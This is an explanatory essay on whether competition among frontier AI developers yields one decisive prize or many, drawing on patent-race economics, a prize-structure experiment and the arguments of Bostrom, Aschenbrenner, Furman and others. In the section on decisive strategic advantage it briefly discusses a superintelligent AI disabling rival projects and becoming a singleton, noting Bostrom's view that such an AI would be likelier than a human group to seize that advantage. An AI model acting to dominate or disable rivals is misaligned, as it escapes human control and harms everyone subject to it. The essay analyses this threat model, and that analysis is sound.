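# Racing among AI developers: one winner-take-all prize or many prizes

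## What makes a race winner-take-all

An AI race is a contest in which companies, and sometimes the states behind them, try to build more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. Many writers on the subject assume that the first to succeed will capture everything of value. Others expect many firms to profit from AI, as they did from most earlier technologies. The disagreement matters because how the rewards are divided affects how hard firms compete. Economists studying patents learned a good deal about this effect decades before today's AI companies existed.

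The companies in this race are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In late 2026 the main American ones are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and xAI (Grok). The leading Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and Xiaomi.

Competition becomes a race when the order in which competitors finish changes what each one gains. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) distinguishes such tournaments, which have winners and losers, from research in which a firm's costs fall a little further the more work it does. The prize is whatever a competitor gains from its final place, such as profit, control of a market or military power, and it can differ between competitors. Heather West, who leads the technology practice at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told the news outlet GZERO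 that several AI races are happening at once, with the United States pursuing the most capable models, China seeking the widest use of its models and Europe focusing on the rules.

A lead is how much earlier one developer reaches a given capability than its nearest rival. West puts Chinese models four to eight months behind the American frontier. Leads are shortened by spillovers, the part of one developer's progress that rivals obtain through publication, hiring, imitation or theft. Decisiveness is how strongly a head start raises the chance of winning the prize. A long lead can be far from decisive if rivals can still catch up before the race ends.

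Suppose three firms compete for a total prize of 100. In a winner-take-all contest, the first to arrive gets all of it, while in this example of a contest with several prizes, the first gets 60, the second 30 and the third 10.

| | One prize | Split prize |
|---|---|---|
| First place | 100 | 60 |
| Second place | 0 | 30 |
| Third place | 0 | 10 |
| Gain from moving third to second | 0 | 20 |
| Gain from moving second to first | 100 | 30 |

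A firm with an equal chance of each place expects about 33 either way. What changes is the value of moving up. If the firm in second place can hire a team that raises its chance of overtaking the leader by ten percentage points, the team is worth 10 under the single prize and 3 under the split. For the firm in third the comparison runs the other way, since one step up earns it 20 under the split and nothing under the single prize. Its only reason to go on under the single prize is the hope of getting all the way to first. (A division of, say, 90, 7 and 3 lies close to the single prize, and the usual name for it is winner-take-most.)

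How decisive an early lead is and how the prize is divided are separate questions. If an early lead gives its holder a 90 per cent chance of finishing first and a 5 per cent chance of each lower place, the leader expects 90 under the single prize and 56 under the split. If the lead gives only a 40 per cent chance of first place and 30 per cent for each of the others, the figures are 40 and 36. So a winner-take-all prize makes an early lead very valuable only if the lead is also decisive.

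The table omits shared hazard, the risk of a catastrophe that harms every competitor no matter which one causes it. This loss lowers the payoffs for first, second and third place by the same amount, so it doesn't change the gain from moving up a place. Most formal models of AI races start from this point.

### Where a single prize comes from

The most obvious source is a legal right such as a patent, which lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a fixed term. But Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, notes that rivals can invent around a patent or infringe it, and that patents give little protection in many industries. Even a patent that rivals cannot get around leaves the losers with something if the old technology still sells. Suppose the old process makes a product for 10 a unit. If the new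 process costs so little to run that its owner would choose to charge 8, firms using the old one cannot compete. If the owner would prefer to charge 12, those firms can undercut it, so it has to keep its price at about 10.

Scale and network effects can also make a race winner-take-all, without any law. The first firm to grow large is hard to dislodge when each new customer lowers the cost of serving the next or makes the product more useful to existing customers, as several internet markets showed. Gilbert describes a related case that requires neither patents nor network effects. If two firms with the same new process would compete its price down to cost, a second inventor could not earn back its research spending, so it stays out and the first firm has the market to itself. This holds only if the second firm can see that the first has succeeded before it commits its own money.

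The remaining source is strategic advantage, where the winner uses what it has won to stop the others by coercion, sabotage or force. Writers on AI call the strong form a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority large enough to impose one's will on all rivals. Political leaders often talk as though AI offered one. Kliment quotes Vladimir Putin's view that whoever masters AI will "rule the world" and Donald Trump's statement that "Whoever wins AI, wins." Neither leader explains in these remarks how the winner would keep everyone else from catching up, though the argument depends on it.

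These sources also differ in how long they last. A patent expires on a known date, and a network's advantage lasts until customers have a reason to leave together. A strategic advantage might never end, so people who expect such an advantage tend to treat second place as worthless.

### What economists learned from patent races

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, asked what happens to research when more firms chase one patent. In his model several identical firms each pay for research once, at the start. Money buys a better chance of discovery in any given month, but luck decides the date. The first to succeed takes a prize of known value and the rest get nothing. Vickers writes the expected profit of one firm in this form:

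*x* × *V* / (*r* + *X*) − *c*(*x*)

Here *V* is the prize, *x* is the firm's rate of success (its chance of discovery per unit of time), *X* is the sum of those rates across all firms, *r* is the rate at which money loses value with delay, and *c*(*x*) is the cost of the research. Adding a rival raises *X*, which lowers each firm's expected return on its spending. Each firm therefore invests less, but the total still rises, and the invention comes sooner on average.

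Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed one thing. Their firms pay for research as they go and stop paying as soon as anybody succeeds. Leaving out a fixed cost of entry, expected profit becomes:

(*x* × *V* − *c*(*x*)) / (*r* + *X*)

Now an additional rival makes each firm work faster. A firm that wins today collects the prize but gives up whatever it could expect from staying in the race. More rivals make staying in the race worth less, so winning today becomes relatively more attractive and the firm raises its effort. This does not happen in Loury's version, because the firm has already sunk its money and more rivals only make it less likely to get that money back.

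In a hypothetical example, the prize is 100, there is no penalty for delay, and a success rate of *x* per year costs 50 × *x*², paid either once or every year.

| Number of firms | Paid at the start: rate of each firm | Average wait | Cost to each | Paid as they go: rate of each firm | Average wait | Expected cost to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 12 months | 12.5 | 0.67 | 9 months | 16.7 |
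| 3 | 0.47 | 8.5 months | 11.1 | 0.80 | 5 months | 13.3 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 6.9 months | 9.4 | 0.86 | 3.5 months | 10.7 |

The rates move in opposite directions, as the two papers found, but each firm's expected spending falls in both halves of the table. Firms that pay at the start spend less because each one buys a lower rate of success. Firms that pay as they go spend more per year, but the race ends so much sooner that they spend less in total. Vickers argues against calling the two results opposites, because a single payment is different from a running cost, and a firm can work harder each month while spending less overall. The two models also agree that more rivals bring the invention forward.

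Loury also concluded that, with the number of firms fixed, each firm invests more than is best for society because it ignores how its investment lowers its rivals' chances of winning. This conclusion depends on the losers getting nothing. If spillovers let them copy part of the winner's work, some of the benefit of a firm's research goes to its rivals, and firms may well invest too little.

Both models have a larger gap, at least for anyone interested in AI, which is that no firm can be ahead. A firm's chance of success next month depends only on its current spending, so a firm that has tried for five years without success has no advantage over a newcomer. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that competition in which no firm can pull ahead is hardly a race.

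*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) adds the missing element of distance. Two players start some way from a finishing line and take turns moving towards it. Bigger moves cost more, each player can see where the other stands, and the first to cross wins an indivisible prize. Vickers gives the example of runners who find speed painful. A runner who starts well behind a capable rival may decide that the pain is pointless, and the rival can then win without running very fast.

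For example, suppose two firms are racing for a prize worth 100 to each. A move costs the square of the distance it covers, and each turn of delay reduces the value of money by a tenth. Firm A is 9 steps from the finish and firm B is 12. A could finish in one move for 81 and make a profit of 19. Finishing in one move would cost B 144, more than the prize, so B needs at least two moves, and A would finish after the first of them. B would lose anything it spent, so it gives up, although it would make a comfortable profit if it had no rival. With B out of the race, A has no need to finish in one move. It does best to cover the distance in three, for a profit of about 57.

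So a single prize does not always produce a frantic race, because the follower may quit and the leader may take its time. The developer nearer the finish can also be the one that quits. If the prize is worth 200 to B and A is 11 steps from the finish, it is worthwhile for B to finish at once but not for A, so A gives up despite being nearer. Who quits also depends on each developer's patience and skill at research.

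This result holds because a given payment always buys the same distance, so the leader can guarantee to stay in front. Fudenberg and colleagues show that some luck in the date of discovery is not enough to change the outcome. In one of their examples, the firm with more experience always has the better odds, both firms would lose money if they raced to the end, and an arbitrarily small head start makes the later firm drop out. The follower stays in only if it has some prospect of becoming the favourite. A race with two stages can give it that prospect, because a lagging firm may happen to finish the preliminary stage first. A delay in seeing what rivals are doing can also help, because the follower can catch up before the leader responds.

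How hard the follower tries, if it stays in the race, is less settled. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. Gilbert describes later simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which the follower may spend more than the leader, because a leader with a large stock of past research can rely on it and do less new work. In a laboratory test with paired players, Kassab and Xie (2025) found that tied players tried hardest, leaders less hard, and followers least. That fits the 1987 result better, though people in a laboratory game are fairly unlike research companies.

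### One prize or ten: a field experiment

All of these models assume a single prize and examine how firms behave. In *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021) varied the prize structure. They ran a software contest with the Mexican office of Thermo Fisher Scientific, a large life-sciences company. It was open to the office's non-management staff, employees of other technology firms in the region, and local science and engineering students. Entrants had 54 hours to design software that would give small clinics and laboratories in Mexico access to expensive equipment. Of the 184 people who signed up, 93 entered alone and 91 entered in 39 teams.

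After contestants chose whether to work in a team, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of two schemes, each worth $15,000. One gave the whole sum to the best entry. The other paid ten entries: $6,000 for first place, $3,000 for second, $1,500 for third, $900 for fourth and $600 for each of the next six. Moving from second place to first was worth $15,000 under the first scheme and $3,000 under the second. Contestants competed only against others under the same scheme. Six industry experts scored the entries for novelty, functionality, ease of use, range of uses and fit to the task. The experts did not know which scheme an entry came from, according to NBER's *The Size of the Prize Affected Technology Innovation Competition* (2020), a summary of an earlier version.

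Entries under the single prize ranked almost 25 per cent higher for novelty, with an average rank score of 3.21 against 2.61 under several prizes. If the schemes made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about four times in a hundred. Single-prize entries also ranked higher on overall quality, but by a smaller margin that could easily be noise, and they showed no advantage on the other four criteria. About a third of contestants submitted something under each scheme, so the single prize did not visibly discourage entry, though most contestants, including the winner of the $15,000, said they would have preferred several prizes.

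Graff Zivin and Lyons take the novelty result as a sign that a single large reward encourages people to risk unproven approaches. This is plausible, and it fits the third firm in the table above, which earns nothing from a safe improvement. But the evidence is thin. Only 42 entries reached the judges, 23 of them from teams, and the researchers treat the comparison between teams and individuals as exploratory.

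The contest also differed from a race because everyone had the same deadline and the money went to the best entry, regardless of when it came in. Finishing early gave no advantage, and entrants could not see a rival pull ahead, which might have made them give up. The experiment is some evidence that a single prize makes people bolder, but it did not test whether it makes them hurry.

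## The case that AI has one decisive prize

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early and detailed account of how the winner of an AI race could stop everyone else from catching up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people, he asked whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead for "complete world domination". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, later based a case for American policy on a similar idea. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that countries with superintelligence would completely dominate countries without it.

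The AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, has developed the idea in detailed scenarios. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast on the group's work, say the first scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In the 2026 sequel, *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

The argument behind these works has four steps:

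1. AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems.
2. The leading developer's advantage then grows.
3. The leader turns that advantage into economic or military power before its rivals catch up.
4. It uses that power to keep them from catching up later.

### AI takes over AI research

Bostrom treats the speed at which an AI system improves as effort divided by difficulty. At first people supply nearly all the effort, but the system supplies more as it gets better at AI research, until it contributes more than all outside effort combined. He calls this point the crossover.

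In one of Bostrom's models, *I* is the system's capability, *c* is a fixed amount of human effort, and each gain in capability makes the next one proportionally easier. Before the crossover, capability grows at the rate *c* × *I*. Afterwards the system's own effort counts too, and the rate becomes (*c* + *I*) × *I*. If human effort alone doubled capability every 18 months, the first doubling after the crossover would take 7.5 months, and capability would grow a thousandfold within 17.9 months. The equation gives infinite capability at 18 months, so it must stop holding before then, and Bostrom offers it only as an illustration.

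This result depends largely on the assumption that improvement gets easier. Bostrom also works through a case in which the difficulty stays constant and the system does all the work of improving itself. Capability then doubles at regular intervals, with no runaway. If each improvement made the next one hard enough, progress would slow even with AI doing all the research.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence about a year after AGI, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The AI Futures Project forecasts an earlier milestone, the automated coder, which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's scenario writers, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli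 Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They made these changes within about three months, mainly because AI coding had improved faster than they expected, so the dates are not settled. Writing software is also only part of research, and a company with automated coders would still need people or other AI systems to decide which experiments are worth running.

### The leader pulls further ahead

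The value of a lead depends on how fast AI goes from human level to far beyond it. Bostrom argues that if this transition took a few days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish it before another began, but that several projects could go through it together if it took decades. For comparison, he looked at six Cold War technologies, from the atomic bomb to missiles with several warheads, and found that the second superpower trailed the first by one to 60 months, which is longer than his fast transition and shorter than his slow one.

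In his example of a transition in between, which lasts a year, AI takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead therefore finishes when its rival is still three months short of the crossover. The lead is still six months, but the leader has been through the fastest part of the growth, which its rival hasn't reached.

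Bostrom argues that imitation, which normally reduces a leader's advantage, may not do so in AI. A developer that falls too far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries. The leader may also be better at keeping secrets, because an AI system has no disgruntled employees for rivals to hire or bribe.

Aschenbrenner is less sure of this step than his conclusion suggests. He thought Chinese spies could easily steal the key algorithms, or even a trained model, from American laboratories and then start their own intelligence explosion. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), a summary by Axios, quotes his warning that the laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. So he argues that the United States could have a growing advantage if it improved its security, which is a weaker claim than that the first developer will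 have one.

People who expect slower progress think that trade, theft and alliances against the frontrunner would keep several projects close together. Kokotajlo (2019) described this view and argued against it in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, though he later acknowledged a big mistake in his argument.

### The advantage becomes power

Aschenbrenner bases his military case on the Gulf War of 1991. He estimates that the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defences, but the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

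Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, each year of lead is worth more than ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would be enough to reproduce the military gap in the Gulf War, but a few months would not. He thinks that even a lead of months could be decisive if AI improved faster still, because the leader might have superhuman hackers able to shut down militaries with older technology. West told Kliment that Chinese models lag by four to eight months, a gap that would be decisive under Aschenbrenner's argument only if AI improved at the faster rate.

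He also expects robots to take over physical work, which could raise economic growth to tens of per cent a year and let the leader build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. If that continued to take years, a century of progress would not fit into a decade and each year of lead would be worth less.

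Nuclear weapons are the largest obstacle, because a state that can destroy its rival's cities is hard to coerce even if the rest of its forces are obsolete. Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, that tiny drones could sabotage them, and that factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon disagrees. He thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Neither view has been tested, so it is reasonable to be quite unsure whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence.

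### The winner keeps its rivals out

According to Bostrom, the leader could disable competing projects and establish a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. This could be a dictatorship, a democracy, an AI system or a set of global rules with effective enforcement. Katja Grace (2014) notes in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on his book, that Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use its advantage this way.

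Aschenbrenner argues that such control might last. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who could turn against them. If robots did this work and obeyed one leader, that leader would have no coup to fear, and a rebellion would have little chance of success. Aschenbrenner hopes that democracies would use the same superiority to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world and stop the spread of dangerous weapons.

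A leader that could do this might still choose not to. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not use them to stop the Soviet programme. A leader that holds back may soon face rivals with the same capability, so to win a permanent prize it must act while it is still far ahead. Rivals may expect this, which gives them a reason to steal the technology or attack early.

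### Why AI might differ from electricity

The steps above don't fit most inventions. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a section he wrote for Grace's post that new technologies usually spread for two reasons. A small group with a good invention is still slower at further research than the rest of the world, and it earns more by selling the invention widely than by keeping it to itself. Anyone who expects AI to give one group a decisive advantage therefore has to show why AI is unusual.

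The main argument for one decisive prize is that AI could replace the human labour that produces further inventions. Electricity powered factories and computers sped up calculation, but people still had to come up with the next idea, and the number of people able to do so grew slowly. A system that can do research itself would remove this limit. Developers could also use a better AI researcher to produce an even better one before applying it to anything else.

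The other difference is that AI models can be copied. It takes decades to raise and educate a scientist, but a developer can run another copy of a trained model as soon as it has the compute. If a company with 1,000 researchers trained a model that could do the work of one of them, and had enough compute to run 100,000 copies, its research workforce would grow about a hundredfold almost at once. Rendall and colleagues argue more generally that AI systems could become far more numerous than people as well as more capable.

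But copying also helps a follower. A trained model, unlike a country's electricity grid, can be stolen, and the thief gets the results of all the work that went into it. This is one reason Aschenbrenner emphasizes security so heavily. The thief would still need compute to run the copies, so a leader with more chips might stay ahead.

Christiano accepted that a very fast and unexpected increase in capability could give a small group a decisive advantage, but he thought this unlikely because the increase would have to be so large. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. By the same arithmetic, a team with $100 billion would need to become about 100 times more productive. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that each of the big technology companies would be willing to invest several times $100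 billion. Larger budgets make Christiano's threshold easier to reach but don't remove it, because a leader's closest rivals may have similar budgets and much the same technology.

### What American officials say

The language of a single prize has become common in American politics. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. In 2025 the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan and called victory by the United States and its allies "imperative" (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against Racing to AGI*). In September 2026, Trump repeated that whoever wins AI wins, and said the United States was ahead of China and all others and would stay there, according to Rendall and colleagues. When Kliment asked West what the prize was, she suggested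 world domination and said she seriously thought this was "partially the theory".

These statements are evidence that the belief is influential, but they are vague about what winning means. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue against racing, point out that a race needs a finish, and that countries do not race to a particular GDP. A decisive strategic advantage would end the race because the winner could dominate everyone else, whereas a rival could retake a lead in model quality or customers the following year. Officials who say the country must win the race at all costs are therefore relying on the strategic version of the argument, whether or not they accept its four steps.

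Companies also benefit when governments see AI as a race for one decisive prize. OpenAI has argued that copyright rules would damage America's prospects against China. A company has good reason to make this argument even if it expects AI to have many winners.

### The commercial version

A weaker claim is that the contest is winner-take-most, with one or two companies taking most of the profit from AI. The losers would be poorer than they had hoped, but nobody would coerce them, and governments would still have authority over the winners.

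RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) describes two ways an early lead could grow without any AI system improving itself. In a development flywheel, people using the product generate data that makes the product better, which attracts more people. In a reinvestment loop, the leader spends its gains on infrastructure that followers cannot match. In some of RAND's simulations, ideas spread and new investment takes time to have an effect, so the follower catches up. In others, the feedback passes a threshold and even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance. RAND focused mainly on competition between countries, but the same mechanisms could operate between firms. The simulations show what each outcome would depend on, but they can't show which one the AI industry is heading for.

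Commercial dominance is easier to undo than strategic dominance. Bostrom mentions that governments could tax a frontrunner, seize it or break it up under competition law. In the comments on Grace's post, Christiano thought governments were much more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to get away with stealing everyone else's. A company can resist such measures only if it has more than commercial power, and the argument then becomes one about strategic dominance.

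Share prices can't settle whether AI has one decisive prize, because they reflect what investors expect, and investors can be wrong. *Which Companies Capture Value from AI* (2026), by the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG), estimates that older business software companies lost some $2 trillion in market value. Shares in IT services, media and outsourcing firms also fell because investors feared lower profit margins, which had not yet appeared in reported earnings. BCG describes markets as "pricing the disruption in advance".

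Even if investors value AI developers correctly, it may be hard to tell from the valuations how many winners there will be. Suppose investors value each of five developers at $2 trillion. They may believe that one of the five will win a $10 trillion prize but have no idea which, or that all five will share the $10 trillion equally. Leaving aside discounts for risk, both beliefs give the same valuations. A breakthrough by one developer would help distinguish them. If investors expected a single prize, that developer would gain value at the expense of the other four, but if they expected five prizes, the others might lose little or even gain.

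Spending plans have the same weakness. A company might spend hundreds of billions on data centres because it expects to win everything, because it expects a healthy share of a large market, or because it fears losing its existing business. Investors may be giving very little thought to the strategic prize. Bostrom expects governments to nationalise any project they believe is close to an intelligence explosion, in which case shareholders might never profit.

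### Does every step have to hold?

The obvious objection to the strategic argument is that it requires four uncertain steps to hold, and all four are less likely to hold than any one of them. To illustrate with an invented figure, if each step has a 70 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the chance that all four hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24 per cent. At those odds, a person who finds every step likely should still conclude that the decisive prize probably doesn't exist.

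This calculation is correct, but its inputs are easy to get wrong. Very fast AI research would make a growing advantage more likely and make that advantage easier to turn into power. Someone who gives AI research automation a 70 per cent chance might therefore give each later step 90 per cent, which makes the result 51 per cent. The calculation also covers only one route to dominance. The economic feedback that RAND describes could lead to dominance without AI taking over AI research.

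The stronger reply is that racing can be worthwhile even if a developer thinks the prize is unlikely to exist. Suppose the prize, if it exists, is worth 1,000, and that racing harder would raise a developer's chance of finishing first from one in three to one in two. The table shows what racing harder is worth at different levels of confidence that the prize exists.

| Chance of each step, given the ones before | Chance that all four hold | Value of racing harder |
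|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 10 |
| 70% | 24% | 40 |
| 90% | 66% | 109 |

At 70 per cent, the developer should be willing to spend up to 40 on racing, although it thinks there is a 76 per cent chance that the race has no special prize. A state that expects to lose 1,000 if its main rival wins would have twice as much reason to race, as long as racing lowers that rival's chance of winning by as much as it raises the state's own.

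The reply works only if the other harms of racing are small. If the developer's loss in a catastrophe would also be 1,000, and racing makes a catastrophe four percentage points more likely, the expected loss cancels the whole gain of 40. Anyone who thinks a small chance of the prize justifies racing should, by the same reasoning, take a small chance of catastrophe into account.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the case for racing as a game between two states. Each gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. In Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the possibility that AGI will lead to "wonder weapons" intensifies this competition between the United States and China, but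 adding shared risks that build up over time can make cooperation possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the payoffs in their game because they think racing increases the danger and makes rivals more likely to race.

One can believe in the decisive prize and still oppose the race for it, as the AI Futures Project does. In *AI 2040*, it proposes that the United States and China delay superintelligence by a decade. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan includes more transparency from AI companies and spreading power across more companies and countries.

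## The case that AI has many prizes and no finish line

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, thinks no one can win the AI race because it has no finish line. He told the Harvard Gazette in *Who'll win AI race?* (2026) that AI companies are spending as if one of them could take most of the market, as Google did in search and Meta in social networking. Furman calls it "far from certain" that AI will turn out the same way.

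In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official now at Stanford, argues that the United States and China are competing in several domains at once, including the best models, chips and data centres, technical standards, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in the others, so each country may end up ahead in some of them. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue more narrowly in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that several companies will keep competing to sell general-purpose AI models.

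### Many firms, many races, no final date

These writers make different claims, and each could be true without the others. Several firms could share the market for years and still be in a race with a finish line, if one of them eventually automated AI research and left the rest behind. There could also be many races, each with a single winner, if one company dominated chips, another models and another robots. And a race can continue forever with the same firm in the lead. Google still has to improve its search engine, but it has led that market for two decades.

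A healthy number of AI developers is evidence that the market has room for several firms, but not that the race will never end. The claim that the race has no finish line matters most for the argument about decisive strategic advantage, because such an advantage would end the race however many firms were in it. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, concentrates on that claim. In a passage the Lowy Institute quotes, he calls himself a sceptic of decisive strategic advantage but not of AI, and sees no "shiny medal for first place". He wants the United States to build more power plants, revive its manufacturing and get companies to use AI.

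### Customers can switch

Furman points out that chatbots lack the network effect that draws people to Facebook because their friends use it. One person can use ChatGPT and another Claude, and neither loses anything. Switching between chatbots has also been fairly easy so far. In a New York Times article, *I thought I understood AI Companies. I couldn't have been more wrong*, he described fierce competition between developers, with costs falling steeply and profits still uncertain.

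Most respondents in a survey reported by Harvard D3, a research institute on digital technology, used several AI products at once rather than choosing one. Narayanan and Kapur note in *Up the Stack* that routing software lets a company send the same request to any provider's model, so changing supplier takes very little work.

Narayanan and Kapur conclude that selling access to models will be a poor business in the long run. They base this on the Bertrand paradox, a standard result in economics about firms that sell identical products. Suppose two developers can each answer a question at a cost of $1. If one charges $3, the other can charge $2.90 and take every customer, and they keep undercutting each other until both charge about $1. Narayanan and Kapur think AI models fit these conditions unusually well because the leading models perform similarly, their developers have similar costs,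 and each developer can serve customers almost anywhere.

Goldstein and Salib see more variety among models. Some people find Claude's manner less irritating than ChatGPT's, and one model may be better at code while another is better at mathematics, so a customer might pay for both indefinitely. Either account leaves room for several firms, but profits would be much higher under Goldstein and Salib's. Firms selling interchangeable models survive on thin margins, whereas a firm can charge more to customers who prefer its product.

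### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. If *C* is the cost of producing a given quantity, and the total *Q* divides into *Q*₁ and *Q*₂, the condition is:

*C*(*Q*) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argues that AI meets this condition because training a model is expensive but answering one more question is cheap. He and Ganesh Sitaraman also warn of what RAND calls a development flywheel, in which user data keeps improving the leader's product. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* likewise treats training costs as pushing the market toward concentration even when no company misbehaves.

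Goldstein and Salib reply that the cost of training matters only in relation to the size of the market. In a made-up example, a model costs 100 to train and 1 for each unit of service. One firm can serve 100 units for 200, but two firms serving 50 each would spend 300, so the second firm is a serious waste. If customers want 10,000 units, one firm spends 10,100 and two spend 10,200. The second firm then adds only about 1 per cent to the total, which customers may gladly pay to have a choice. Goldstein and Salib put OpenAI's 2025 costs at roughly $1 billion for training and $5 billion for running its models, and its revenue at more than $10 billion.

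People who see many prizes in AI also doubt that user data helps the leader much. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts difficult problems, software checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This depends more on well-designed problems and test environments than on records of customers' chats. Training too much on what users like can make a model worse, as OpenAI found when one of its models became excessively flattering.

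Goldstein and Salib also argue that following is much cheaper than leading. They cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion would cost about $600 million to match after six months, $350 million after a year and $125 million after two years. Imitation is therefore not yet cheap after six months, although Goldstein and Salib say it is.

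A follower saves far more by accepting a slightly weaker model. Goldstein and Salib say that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute. If it took 1,000 times as much, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would get about 79 per cent of the leader's performance. That would be enough for some work but not for the hardest problems.

Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023, and DeepSeek reported in late 2024 that it had trained a much better one for just over $5 million. Critics object that the $5 million leaves out the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that other developers can now repeat DeepSeek's method without paying for the discovery. The second answer is stronger because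 followers benefit from research they did not fund. But a company that wants to lead still has to pay for research, which costs much more than one training run.

### Many prizes may be small prizes

If rivals keep catching up, AI could be enormously valuable while its developers earn little. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible world in 2045 in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year at a profit margin of 1 per cent, about the same as an American grocery chain's. Each would make $100 billion a year, roughly what the most profitable technology companies make now, even though the world economy would be six times as large.

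Narayanan and Kapur cite projections of $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. They calculate that the industry would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion in annual revenue to earn that back over five years at a net margin of 5 per cent. Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, raised a similar worry in *Ενα κρύο ντους για τη μανία της ΤΝ* (2026), a column for the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. He wrote that no model seemed to have gained a lasting advantage, and that it was hard to see where the profits would come from unless developers specialised, merged or colluded. A merger would raise profits by reducing the number of winners, so today's competition may not last even if AI is not a natural monopoly.

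### Most customers do not need the best model

Furman compares frontier developers to engineers who keep building faster cars. A racing driver cares whether a car can do 400 or 500 miles an hour, but everybody else would be content with 100. Furman thinks developers may be racing to serve a shrinking group of customers who need the very best. Kahl makes the same point about countries, saying that the best Chinese models are already almost as good as the best American ones for drafting text, translating documents, routine coding and customer service.

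In an illustrative market, customers spend 100 a year on AI. Customers who need the best model account for 10 per cent of the spending, and customers who accept one that is six months old account for the other 90 per cent. One developer is six months ahead of four equal rivals. Only that developer can sell to the customers who need the best model, and it keeps 60 per cent of that revenue as profit because nobody can undercut it. All five developers share the other sales equally and keep 5 per cent of the revenue as profit. Profits are before the cost of training. The table also shows what happens if customers who need the best model account for more of the spending.

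| Spending that needs the best model | Leader's revenue | Each rival's revenue | Leader's profit | Each rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 18 | 6.9 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 60 | 10 | 30.5 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

In the top row, five developers share the sales, but the market is close to winner-take-most by profit, because the leader has 28 per cent of the revenue and about two-thirds of the profit. That profit is small, though. Leading is worth 6 a year more than following, or 3 if the lead lasts six months, so a developer that spends more than 3 extra to gain a six-month lead would have done better to follow. If every customer needed the best model, the same lead would be worth 30.

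Much depends on whether customers' idea of "good enough" changes. If they only ever want help with emails, followers will satisfy them no matter how far ahead the leader gets. But people who use AI for emails today may later want it to run a department, and their standards would then rise with the frontier. They might then stop accepting a six-month-old model, and the four rivals could lose their share of the 90 per cent.

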